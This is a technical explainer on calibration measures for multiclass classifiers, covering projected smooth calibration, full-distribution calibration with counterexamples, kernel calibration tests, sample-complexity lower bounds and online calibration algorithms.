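For a set T of outcomes, v_T is the sum of their forecast probabilities, and y_T is 1 if the outcome falls in T and 0 otherwise. This turns the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast about T. A natural test is to take all cases where v_T is at least some threshold b, such as 0.8, and compare the average v_T with how often the outcome falls in T. In the template, this test uses a weight of 0 when v_T is below b and 1 otherwise.

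These hard thresholds cause two problems, one of which is computational. Finding the worst combination of set and threshold is a form of a well-known learning problem, which is to find the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of cases when no boundary separates them perfectly. Here the two kinds are forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Decision calibration has the same difficulty, since it also relies on hard boundaries between forecasts.

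The other problem is instability. In Gopalan and Hu's example with forecasts of 0.501 and 0.499, a test that jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.5 measures the full error of 0.499, although moving each forecast by 0.001 would remove it.

Smooth tests avoid the jump by using the weight φ(v_T), where φ takes values between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than its input does. Between 0.499 and 0.501, φ can change by at most 0.002, so the largest error a smooth test can find in that example is about 0.0005.

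Smooth tests are less sensitive to real errors. In the animal example, a hard test can switch from 1 at a forecast of 0.5 to −1 at 0.8, while a smooth test can change by only 0.3 over the same distance. The largest smooth error for "animal" is therefore 0.03, even though the average gap between forecast and frequency is 0.2. A small smooth calibration error does not imply that this gap is small.

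Projected smooth calibration allows more tests. A test may use any weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + a_Kv_K with coefficients between −1 and 1, not only the total probability of a set. A set is the special case where each coefficient is 0 or 1, and a severity score averaged over possible diagnoses is another special case. Each outcome may also have its own coefficients and its own φ. This recovers some of the lost sensitivity. In the animal example, with coefficients of 1 for cat and dog and −1 for car and tree, the sums for the four forecasts range from −0.6 to 0.6 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8, and tests on all four outcomes together give an error of at least 0.12.

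### What it guarantees for each set

If the projected smooth calibration error is at most α, every set T has a smooth calibration error of at most α. A result in Gopalan and Hu's survey then implies that some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no predictor has forecasts that differ from v_T by at most 2α on average. With α = 0.05, the model's probability of "animal" would differ from a perfectly calibrated predictor's by at most 0.1 on average. The same holds for "vehicle" or any other set, including sets nobody considered when checking the model.

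However, the calibrated predictor in this guarantee may use information that the forecasts do not contain. If it can only relabel the existing forecasts, for instance by replacing every 0.8 with 0.6, the distance can be much larger, up to the order of the square root of α.

### How an algorithm checks every set

The algorithm works because a polynomial of degree about 1/α can approximate any smooth φ to within a fraction of α. Each test then becomes a polynomial in the K probabilities, and a kernel method, a standard way to fit such functions through pairwise comparisons, can find a good test directly.

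The calculation uses a held-out set of forecasts with known outcomes. For each outcome, the weight at a forecast v is proportional to the sum of the held-out errors for that outcome, each multiplied by the similarity between its forecast v′ and v. The similarity is 1 + v·v′ + (v·v′)² + … up to the chosen degree, where v·v′ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The weight is therefore high where similar forecasts were too low and negative where they were too high.

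If the resulting test finds an error, the procedure shifts the model's probabilities in the direction the test indicates and checks again. Each correction lowers the squared loss by at least a fixed amount, so the procedure must eventually stop. The final model satisfies the calibration condition and has no higher squared loss than the original. Without the requirement on loss, a model could satisfy the condition by always predicting the base rates.

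For K outcomes, the time and the number of cases are both K^O(1/α), where the exponent is proportional to 1/α. This is polynomial in K for any fixed α, but it grows very quickly as α shrinks. If the exponent were exactly 1/α, ten outcomes would give 10^10 at α = 0.1 and 10^20 at α = 0.05, while 1,000 outcomes would give 10^30 at α = 0.1. These worst-case bounds are far from a practical guarantee for a large classifier.

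If only sets of at most m outcomes matter, m replaces K as the base of the large power, and the remaining dependence on K is a much smaller power. The problem is therefore much smaller for a user who asks only about pairs of diagnoses than for one who may ask about any group. Restricting the tests to one family of S-shaped curves lowers the exponent from about 1/α to about log(1/α), but removes the guarantee of closeness to a calibrated predictor for each set.

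Better algorithms could lower the exponent, but only to a point. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both K and 1/α if a well-studied problem about random logical formulas is as hard as researchers believe. In this literature, "efficient" means that running time does not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, so an efficient algorithm may still be slow at high precision.

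Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, use a different method to keep the number of samples polynomial. They keep the whole vector and sort the forecasts into bins of similar vectors, but combine the errors differently. For each bin and outcome, they multiply the gap by the bin's share of the cases and raise the result to a power p greater than 1. They then sum over all bins and outcomes and take the p-th root. With p = 1, this would be the usual calibration error. A larger p gives rare bins much less weight, so the algorithm can focus on the common ones.

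This makes the measure insensitive to errors spread thinly across many bins. Suppose a model's forecasts fall evenly into 10,000 bins, and in every bin cat and dog are 0.1 too high while car and tree are 0.1 too low. With p = 2, the error is 0.002. A projected smooth test with a constant weight on cat and dog gives 0.2, because it adds the errors across bins. Projected smooth calibration is the more useful guarantee for users who will ask about sets of outcomes. The method of Bairaktari and Nguyen is better suited to a model that repeatedly gives the same few vectors, because it can check each of them in full.

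### Calibrated answers that do not add up

Projected smooth calibration compares the forecasts for each set with a calibrated predictor for that set. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum note that these predictors need not be consistent with one another, as the animal example shows. "Cat" and "dog" are already calibrated and need no change, but recalibrating "animal" on its own replaces 0.8 with 0.6, 0.5 with 0.7, and 0.2 with 0. For an image in the first row, the calibrated answers are then 0.4 for a cat, 0.4 for a dog, and 0.6 for either, although the first two sum to 0.8.

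No probability distribution fits these numbers, since the probability that an image shows a cat or a dog cannot be less than the sum of the two separate probabilities. Someone trading bets at these prices could buy a bet on "animal" for 0.6, sell bets on "cat" and "dog" for 0.4 each, and make a certain profit of 0.2. Yet each number is correct for its own group of images. The 0.4 for a cat is an average over the first two rows, the 0.4 for a dog is an average over the first and third, and the 0.6 describes the first row alone.

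Keeping the original vector ensures that the numbers add up, but the vector can still be miscalibrated. In the 40 cases with three outcomes, the forecast for every set is exactly calibrated and all the sums are consistent, yet among the ten cases with the forecast (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the outcomes occur in proportions 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A stronger guarantee would be that the model is close to a single predictor that is calibrated for the whole vector, but checking even roughly how close it is takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

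## Calibration of the whole distribution, and when the top answer is enough

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) considers a model that predicts the probabilities of tumour grades 1 to 4. The probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for one patient and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for another. As with the two driving forecasts, the top answer and its confidence are the same, but the predicted chance of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 for the first patient and 0.4 for the second.

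Full-distribution calibration covers the difference. For every probability vector v that the model gives, and every outcome i, it requires

P(Y = i | p(X) = v) = vᵢ

where p(X) is the model's vector for case X. Of all the patients who receive (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), half must have grade 1, a tenth grade 2, a tenth grade 3 and three tenths grade 4.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues state the same condition using a calibration function r, where r(v) is the vector of true outcome frequencies among the cases for which the model predicts the vector v. A model has full-distribution calibration if r(v) = v for every v it predicts. The weaker notions only compare averages of r(v) with averages of v.

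### Why it implies the other notions

Take any yes-or-no question whose forecast probability depends only on the vector, such as "is it outcome 2?" or "is the top answer right?". Let A(v) be the set of outcomes for which the answer is yes, and a(v) their summed probability. If the whole distribution is calibrated, the answer is yes with frequency a(v) among the cases that received v. Now pool all the vectors for which a(v) = q. The frequency is q for each of these vectors, so it is also q for the pool:

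P(Y ∈ A(v) | a(v) = q) = E[P(Y ∈ A(v) | v) | a(v) = q] = E[a(v) | a(v) = q] = q

This is classwise calibration if A(v) is always the single outcome i, subset calibration if A(v) is a fixed set of outcomes, and confidence calibration if A(v) is the top answer. The same steps give top-label calibration if we pool only vectors with the same top answer.

*Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) proves several of these cases and notes that earlier work called the other notions weaker without explaining why. It also covers shortlists. If a fully calibrated model gives its two most likely diagnoses a combined probability of 0.9, one of the two is correct in 90 per cent of such cases.

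### Six forecasts that pass all the other tests

Calibration of the top answer does not imply calibration across all outcomes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show this using an example with three outcomes and six equally common forecasts, one for each ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| | Forecast vector | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
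| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| D | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| E | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| F | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

The confidence is 0.6 in all six rows. The top answer is right with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6, so confidence calibration holds.

For the classwise test, each outcome has each of the three probabilities in exactly two rows. The next table lists the true frequencies in those rows.

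| Outcome | When its forecast is 0.1 | When its forecast is 0.3 | When its forecast is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 and 0.0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 and 0.0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

Every pair averages to its forecast, so classwise calibration holds. With three outcomes, subset calibration then holds too. A forecast of 0.6 always ranks first, so the last column also shows top-label calibration. The other two columns show calibration for the second and third ranks, because 0.3 always ranks second and 0.1 always third. The model therefore passes even the top-K-label test for all three ranks.

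Yet none of the six vectors matches the actual outcome frequencies. In rows A, D and E, the first outcome is 0.1 more frequent than forecast and the second is 0.1 less frequent. In rows B, C and F, these errors are reversed. Someone who receives forecast B would expect the first outcome in one case out of ten, but it never happens. A bettor who trusted the vectors could lose money.

The errors cancel because the rows are linked in a ring by shared probabilities. A and B give the first outcome the same probability, B and D give the second outcome the same probability, and the links continue through C, E and F back to A. The error changes sign at each step around the ring. Each coarse group that involves the first or second outcome contains two neighbours, so it combines an error of 0.1 with an error of −0.1. The third outcome has no errors. The miscalibration therefore appears only in a test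 that keeps all six vectors separate.

The total Brier score would not show the miscalibration either. The model's expected score is 0.54, the same as if all six forecasts were true. This holds for any classwise calibrated model, because the expected Brier score is a sum of one term per outcome, and each term depends only on how often that outcome occurs at each forecast probability. The miscalibration appears only when the score is split by forecast vector, into a calibration loss of 0.02 and a refinement loss of 0.52.

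### Which notion implies which

The table below shows whether a model that satisfies the notion of calibration in a given row must also satisfy the one in a given column. Each "no" is labeled with a counterexample. "Two patients" is the pair of patient types with confidence 0.6, and "constant forecast" is the model that always predicts (0.6, 0.4, 0) when the true frequencies are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. "40 cases" and "cat or dog" are the examples used for classwise calibration, and "six forecasts" is the example in the table above.

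| | Confidence | Top-label | Classwise | Subset | Full-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | – | no: two patients | no: constant forecast | no: constant forecast | no: six forecasts |
| Top-label | yes | – | no: constant forecast | no: constant forecast | no: six forecasts |
| Classwise | no: 40 cases | no: 40 cases | – | no: cat or dog | no: six forecasts |
| Subset | no: 40 cases | no: 40 cases | yes | – | no: six forecasts |
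| Full-distribution | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

The six forecasts satisfy the other four notions at once, so even all four together do not imply full-distribution calibration.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) disagrees with this table. It arranges the common calibration errors in a chain in which a classwise error of zero implies a confidence error of zero. The proof starts from a condition that holds for each fixed outcome, then replaces the fixed outcome with the top answer, which changes from case to case. The 40 cases show that this step is invalid, since their classwise error is 0 and their confidence error is 0.025. The confidence test is therefore still needed when the classwise error is low.

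The same paper also shows that the hidden error can be large. For any model that can output every possible forecast vector, there is some distribution of data for which the confidence and classwise errors are both zero, but the root-mean-square distance between the forecast vectors and the true frequencies is at least √(0.99 − 1/n), where n is the number of outcomes. For ten outcomes, this is 0.94. For comparison, the distance is 1.41 if a model is certain of one outcome and a different one always happens.

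An error of that size is possible if every forecast gives the outcomes nearly equal probabilities, but each forecast vector always comes with the same outcome. With ten outcomes, the squared distance is then about 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, which gives a distance of 0.95. Coarse groups mix many such vectors, so the outcome frequencies in each group can still match the average forecast. This is a worst case over all conceivable data and can't be used to estimate how far off a typical network is.

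### When a weaker notion is enough

With two outcomes, as already noted, top-label and classwise calibration are each enough, but confidence calibration is not.

Classwise calibration is also enough, for any number of outcomes, if no two of the model's vectors give the same probability to the same outcome. A model that outputs only (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) meets this condition. Each probability then determines the whole vector, so the classwise groups are the same as the full-distribution groups. This helps little with a neural network, because any practical test has to use bins, which group different vectors together and let their errors cancel again.

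High confidence is the more useful case. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99, it has only 0.01 to divide among all the other outcomes, which leaves little room for error. Total variation distance measures the size of such errors. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same set of outcomes.

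Consider a vector with confidence 1 − ε, and let r be the true frequency of its top answer. The forecast and the true frequencies both sum to 1, so the total amount by which some forecasts are too high equals the total amount by which others are too low. Either total equals the total variation distance. There are two possibilities:

- If r is at least 1 − ε, the forecast for the top answer is not too high. Any forecasts that are too high belong to the other outcomes, which have a total probability of only ε. The distance is therefore at most ε.
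- If r is less than 1 − ε, the forecast for the top answer is too high. Any forecasts that are too low belong to the other outcomes, which together occur with frequency 1 − r. The distance is therefore at most 1 − r.

So the distance is at most the larger of ε and 1 − r, which is at most ε + (1 − r). If the model is confidence calibrated, 1 − r averages ε over all cases with this confidence, so the average distance is at most 2ε.

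At a confidence of 0.99, the distance between the forecast and the true frequencies is at most 0.02 on average, for any set of outcomes. The bound is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.8 at 0.6, which is almost no guarantee. In the table of six forecasts, where the confidence is 0.6, the actual distance is 0.1. For a confidence-calibrated model with error rate ε, the distance averaged over all forecasts is at most 2ε. If the model is overconfident by δ on average, the bound rises to 2ε + δ.

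The factor of 2 is needed. Suppose a model gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) in 99 per cent of cases, and the first outcome always happens. In the other 1 per cent it gives (0.99, 0, 0.01), and the second outcome always happens. The top answer is right 99 per cent of the time overall, so both confidence and top-label calibration hold. The distance is 0.01 for the common forecast and 1 for the rare one, which averages to 0.0199. If the top answer were right 99 per cent of the time for each vector separately, the distance could not exceed 0.01.

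Gupta and Ramdas likewise consider confidence calibration most applicable in high-accuracy settings. If a model gives grade III cancer a probability of 95 per cent and the only decision is whether to treat for it, top-label calibration is enough, because the division of the other 5 per cent between grades I and II does not affect the decision. The division matters when those grades call for different treatments.

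### A rare outcome with a high cost

A small distance between two distributions can still have serious consequences. Suppose a model gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) and the true frequencies are (0.99, 0, 0.01). The top answer is perfectly calibrated and the distance is only 0.01, but the model gives zero probability to an outcome that happens once in a hundred cases.

If the first outcome costs nothing, the second 1 and the third 1,000, the expected cost per case is 0.01 under the forecast but actually 10, a thousand times as much. Someone who relied on the forecast would see no reason to pay even 1 per case for protection against the third outcome.

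The error in an expected cost is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest costs. With costs from 0 to 1,000, guaranteeing an average error below 1 requires an average distance below 0.001. To guarantee that from confidence calibration alone, the 2ε bound requires a confidence of at least 0.9995. The confidence needed therefore depends on the stakes. Medicine has many high-stakes cases, and Gruber and Buettner point out that the probability of an aggressive cancer can be a reason to act even if another diagnosis is more likely.

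### Calibrated forecasts and true probabilities

Widmann and colleagues are too generous when they write that calibrated confidence lets one "partly trust" a model's forecasts and full-distribution calibration lets one "fully trust" them. Even a calibrated probability vector gives only the average outcome frequencies across all the cases that received it.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60 per cent of whom have cancer. The model is calibrated, but the group might consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 per cent do. The figure of 0.6 would then be wrong for every person in the group, even though it matches the average.

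The Brier score separates this error from the others. A forecast of 0.6 for everyone in the group has no calibration loss and a refinement loss of 0.48. Of this, 0.16 is irreducible, because nobody can predict which members of the 20 per cent subgroup have cancer. The other 0.32 is what Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. A model that distinguished the two subgroups would avoid it, but both models would get a perfect result on a calibration test.

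A model can have good accuracy and still have grouping loss. If it gives 0.7 to a group in which some people have a true probability of 0.6 and others 0.8, its top answer is the best one for everyone in the group, but the probability is wrong for each of them.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* warns that calibration is easily confused with giving the true probability for each input, a stricter condition that is much harder to meet. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found papers that wrongly define calibrated scores as the true probabilities.

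Measuring grouping loss directly would require the true probability for each input, which is generally unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead take cases with similar confidence, divide them into regions of similar inputs, and compare the outcome frequencies between regions. If the frequency is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.02. It may be larger, because the comparison misses differences within a region. They found grouping loss this way in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

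## How much data it takes to check the whole distribution

The direct way to check full-distribution calibration is to collect all the cases that received the same probability vector and count their outcomes. If the model rounds its probabilities to tenths, there are 66 possible vectors for 3 outcomes, 92,378 for 10, and about 4 × 10^13 for 100. At a hundred cases per vector, checking ten outcomes would take more than nine million cases, while CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. This is a worst case, because a confident classifier produces only a small fraction of these vectors.

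As Bairaktari and Nguyen observe, a probability vector rounded to tenths has at most ten non-zero entries, so the number of possible vectors grows roughly as K^10 for K outcomes, which is slower than exponential. But tenths are too coarse for 100 outcomes, where the average probability is 0.01 and most entries would round to zero. Rounding to hundredths gives about 5 × 10^58 possible vectors for 100 outcomes. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/K, each extra outcome multiplies the number of vectors by about four.

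### A limit that no method avoids

A cleverer method than binning might seem to solve this. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that none can in general. They consider any procedure that examines n cases, each consisting of a forecast vector and its outcome, and then accepts or rejects the model. It must accept every perfectly calibrated model with probability at least 2/3. It must also reject, with probability at least 2/3, every model whose distance to calibration is at least α. This distance is the smallest average difference, summed over outcomes, between the model's forecasts and those of a perfectly calibrated predictor. For large enough K, any such procedure needs

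n ≥ (c/α)^((K−1)/2)

where c is a fixed constant. When α is smaller than c, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The procedure does not even have to measure the error or judge borderline models, so measuring the usual calibration error of the whole vector is at least as hard.

The proof compares two models that use the same very large set of well-separated vectors, each vector equally often. In the first model, the outcome of every case is drawn afresh from the probabilities in its vector, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, a single outcome is drawn for each vector from those same probabilities, and it then occurs every time the model gives that vector. The second model is badly miscalibrated because, for example, the second outcome might occur every time it gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

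Data can distinguish the two models only if some vector appears more than once, because until then each outcome is a random draw with the forecast probabilities under both models. The wait for a repeat is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With N equally common vectors, an even chance of a repeat takes about 1.2√N cases, which is about 360 for 92,378 vectors and 7.7 million for 4 × 10^13. The number of separated vectors grows exponentially with K, so the number of cases needed does too.

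Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove the same bound for full smooth calibration, where the weight on each outcome can be any function of the whole vector that changes no faster than the vector does. If the vectors are at least ε apart, a smooth weight can still change enough between neighbours to detect an error of at least ε/12 in the fixed-outcome model. Projected smooth calibration needs less data because each of its weights depends on only one weighted sum of the probabilities.

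Both bounds are much less informative when there are few outcomes. With the constants in the proof, a procedure that must reject every model with a full smooth calibration error of 0.02 or more needs at least 3 × 10^15 cases for 100 outcomes. For ten outcomes, the lower bound is only 17 cases, though the true requirement may be far higher.

### Errors that vary smoothly

In the fixed-outcome model, the error changes abruptly from one vector to the next. In real models the error may vary more smoothly, and a test can use this. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a finite sample can reveal miscalibration only if the gap between forecasts and true frequencies varies smoothly enough with the forecast, and that continuity alone is not enough.

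One calibration test sorts the forecasts into bins at several scales and subtracts the error that chance would produce. It rejects the model if the remaining error at any scale is larger than a calibrated model would plausibly have. Coarse bins detect broad errors and fine bins detect local ones, so the user does not have to choose one number of bins in advance.

Smoothness reduces the number of cases needed, but that number still depends heavily on the number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues relate the problem to the classical one of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. In d dimensions, the smallest difference detectable with n cases shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where s measures smoothness. A probability vector over K outcomes has K − 1 dimensions. If s = 1, meaning the gap changes at most in proportion to changes in the forecast, halving the smallest detectable error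 takes 8 times as many cases for 3 outcomes, about 90 times as many for 10, and more than 10^15 times as many for 100.

### Comparing cases in pairs

Widmann and colleagues propose a measure that needs no bins, the kernel calibration error. It uses pairs of cases. As before, v is the forecast vector and y is the outcome written as a vector, and v′ and y′ belong to a second, independent case. In its simplest form, the squared error is

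KCE² = E[k(v, v′) × ⟨y − v, y′ − v′⟩]

Here k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is k = exp(−distance/ν), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger width ν makes it fall more slowly.

The product in angle brackets is positive if the two prediction errors point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions. In a calibrated model, the errors for any predicted vector average to zero, so the products do too. If a model gives the same outcome too much probability whenever it produces similar vectors, the products are positive on average.

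The formula can be computed directly from forecasts and individual outcomes, so it needs no bins. For a broad class of kernels, including the one above, the kernel error is zero if and only if the model has full-distribution calibration.

The model that always predicts (0.6, 0.4, 0) when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0, 0.4) has an average error of (0, −0.4, 0.4). Because all its predictions are identical, its squared kernel error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, the same as its calibration loss.

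The kernel error also detects the miscalibration in the six forecasts that pass all the weaker tests. With total variation distance and ν = 0.5, its square is about 0.0005, compared with a calibration loss of 0.02. The square is small because only one random pair in six shares the same vector, and neighbouring vectors have opposite errors that partly cancel. A narrower kernel, with ν = 0.1, raises it to 0.0027. The choice of kernel therefore matters, and Widmann and colleagues leave it open.

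### From pairs to p-values

Averaging the product over pairs of cases gives an estimate of the squared kernel error, but including pairs that match a case with itself biases the estimate upwards. Widmann and colleagues give two unbiased alternatives. The first uses every pair of different cases, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 cases. The second splits those cases into 5,000 separate pairs, which is much faster but noisier. Both can give negative estimates by chance.

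The kernel error has no natural unit, so a value of 0.003 is hard to interpret by itself. The paper converts it into a p-value, the probability that a calibrated model would produce an estimate at least this large. For the kernel above and an unbiased estimate t from n cases, with n even, the p-value is at most exp(−nt²/16) for any data distribution. This bound is very loose. With 10,000 cases, t must reach about 0.07 to bring the bound down to 0.05, so a test based on it would miss the six forecasts.

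Tests based on large-sample approximations are much more sensitive. They use a normal distribution for the estimator based on separate pairs and resampling for the estimator based on all pairs. With all pairs and ν = 0.5, chance variation in the six-forecast example is about 0.34/n, so a few thousand cases would be enough to detect an error of 0.0005.

Widmann and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data from one calibrated model and two miscalibrated ones, with ten possible outcomes and only 250 cases per data set. In one miscalibrated model, half of the cases had the first outcome regardless of the forecast. In the other, all ten outcomes were equally likely regardless of the forecast. The large-sample tests rejected the calibrated model about as often as intended, and the all-pairs test was good at detecting the two miscalibrated ones. An existing test based on binned calibration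 error rejected the calibrated model too often.

The binned error also became more misleading as the number of outcomes grew, with high values even for calibrated models. The kernel estimates did not have this problem, although in some experiments with 100 and 1,000 outcomes the estimates from separate pairs fell into several clusters.

### Above zero, but too small to detect

The kernel error is easy to estimate and is zero only under full-distribution calibration. But it can be extremely small for a badly calibrated model, so a modest sample may not distinguish it from zero. These results are therefore consistent with the exponential lower bound.

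In the fixed-outcome model from the proof, the error for one vector gives no information about the error for another, so pairs with different vectors contribute nothing when averaged over the random choice of outcomes. Only pairs with the same vector contribute, and they make up 1/N of all pairs. Their average product is less than 1, so the squared kernel error is below 1/N on average. This bound is about 10^−5 for 92,378 vectors and about 2 × 10^−14 for 4 × 10^13, even though the forecasts are badly wrong. A modest sample can estimate the kernel error to within 0.01, but it cannot distinguish errors this small from zero.

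The simulations with 250 cases were much easier because similar vectors had similar errors, so many pairs contributed to the total.

A related kernel statistic for measuring the difference between two distributions behaves the same way. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) found that it falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, even when another standard measure of the difference stays constant.

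A low p-value from a kernel test is good evidence of miscalibration, but when there are many outcomes, a high p-value is only weak evidence of calibration. *h-calibration* (2025) calls kernel methods unsuitable for full-distribution calibration because they tend to overfit in high dimensions. This is a fair objection to using the kernel error to recalibrate a model, which is the paper's subject, but it does not undermine a test that has already found miscalibration.

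Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, object that unbiased kernel errors are hard to interpret, and they prefer to estimate the calibration loss itself. They propose comparing estimators by how well each predicts the product of the errors for two held-out cases from their forecast vectors, and choosing the one with the lowest squared prediction error. Applying the chosen estimator to pairs of identical vectors then gives an estimate of the calibration loss.

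This makes estimators easier to compare, but the lower bound still applies. Held-out cases from a neural network almost never share exactly the same forecast vector, so the estimator has to rely on cases with similar vectors instead. That works only if the true frequencies vary continuously with the forecast, and in practice slowly enough for the available data to show the pattern.

### Giving less weight to rare vectors

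Another way to reduce the cost is to give rare vectors less weight, as the measure of Bairaktari and Nguyen does. With m(b) for the share of cases in bin b and gapⱼ(b) for the gap between forecast and frequency for outcome j, their ℓp calibration error is

Errₚ = (Σ_b Σⱼ (m(b) × gapⱼ(b))^p)^(1/p)

The usual calibration error, at p = 1, takes an exponential amount of data to check. At the other extreme, p = ∞, the error depends only on the largest product m(b) × gapⱼ(b).

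For every p above 1, their algorithm can recalibrate a given model to an error of at most ε using about 1/β² cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where β = ε^(p/(p−1)) / 2^(1/(p−1)). The number of outcomes, K, appears only in a logarithm, so the number of cases does not grow exponentially with K. The number of cases does rise very steeply as p approaches 1.

| p | Approximate number of cases | For ε = 0.1 |
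|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1/ε² | 100 |
| 2 | 4/ε⁴ | 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 16/ε⁶ | 1.6 × 10^7 |
| 1.1 | 2^20/ε^22 | 10^28 |

The algorithm is practical because it can ignore any bin whose share of cases is well below β, which leaves at most a small multiple of 1/β bins. It corrects the forecasts in these bins and merges bins whose corrected forecasts are nearly the same. The model's squared loss rises by at most about β, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

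For p = 2, apart from small differences within bins, the squared error is a squared kernel calibration error with a similarity of 1 for two vectors in the same bin and 0 otherwise. It can therefore miss the same kind of miscalibration. A badly calibrated model that spreads its forecasts evenly over many bins can meet a target of 0.1 without any correction.

### Producing calibrated forecasts in sequence

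Checking a given model is a different problem from producing calibrated forecasts. Producing them is trivial when the data distribution is fixed, because the forecaster can always give the base rates. It is difficult in online calibration, where the forecaster gives a probability vector in each round and then sees the outcome. The outcomes may follow no fixed distribution, and an adversary who knows the forecaster's method may choose them. The forecaster must randomise, because the adversary could otherwise exploit every forecast.

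In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra showed that calibration is possible even then. Their method uses a fine grid of probability vectors and needs (1/ε)^Θ(K) rounds to reduce the average calibration error to ε, where Θ(K) means an exponent proportional to K. All later methods also needed a number of rounds exponential in K, until Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) lowered the number to about K^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

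Peng's forecaster chooses at random among about log(K)/ε² simple sub-forecasters, each of which reports the outcome frequencies over a recent period of a different length. A sub-forecaster does badly only if the outcomes in successive periods differ a lot from the earlier average. The outcomes within each period must then be more predictable than the outcomes overall, which leaves less uncertainty for sub-forecasters that use shorter periods. The total uncertainty is at most log K, so the sub-forecasters can't do badly at every period length. With L period lengths, the average error is about √(log K / L), so about log(K)/ε² sub-forecasters are enough to reduce it to ε.

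*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) lowered the number of rounds to K^O(1/ε). After every round, its algorithm stores a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from the most recent outcome to the oldest. After three rounds, the latest outcome has 65 per cent of the weight, the one before it 22 per cent, and the oldest 13 per cent. To make a forecast, the algorithm picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights. Neither the target error nor the number of rounds has to be specified in advance.

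The table compares the three results for ε = 0.1. It sets unknown constants in the exponents to 1 and leaves out logarithmic factors, so the figures show only how the bounds grow.

| Outcomes | Foster and Vohra, (1/ε)^K | Peng, K^(1/ε²) | Fishelson and Mohri, K^(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^100 | 10^10 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^200 | 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 10^300 | 10^30 |

The newer methods are better when there are many outcomes and moderate accuracy is enough. At this accuracy, Peng's bound is worse than the old one for both 10 and 100 outcomes. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that if there are enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with some power of 1/ε, which limits further progress on accuracy.

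These are worst-case results, and ordinary data can require far fewer rounds. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about K/ε^(s+2) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the true outcome probabilities vary in only s dimensions. If the probabilities never change, s is 0, and 1,000 outcomes take about 100,000 rounds for ε = 0.1. If they are always a mixture of three fixed distributions, s is at most 2, and the same task takes about 10 million rounds. The algorithm does not require s as an input, and it also works for multicalibration. Both this paper and *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) prove that the amount of data multicalibration needs in the worst case has an exponent that grows with the length of the forecast vector.

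### What this offers someone with a trained model

The online results do not help to check a trained model, because the forecasters of Peng and of Fishelson and Mohri choose their own vectors and never use the inputs. A medical forecaster like this would base a patient's probabilities on the diagnoses of recent patients, not on the patient's own scan. Its forecasts could be well calibrated and still be useless for telling one patient from another. Such forecasters are useful where no reliable model is available and outcomes may change unpredictably, or where calibration is a step towards another guarantee, as in repeated games.

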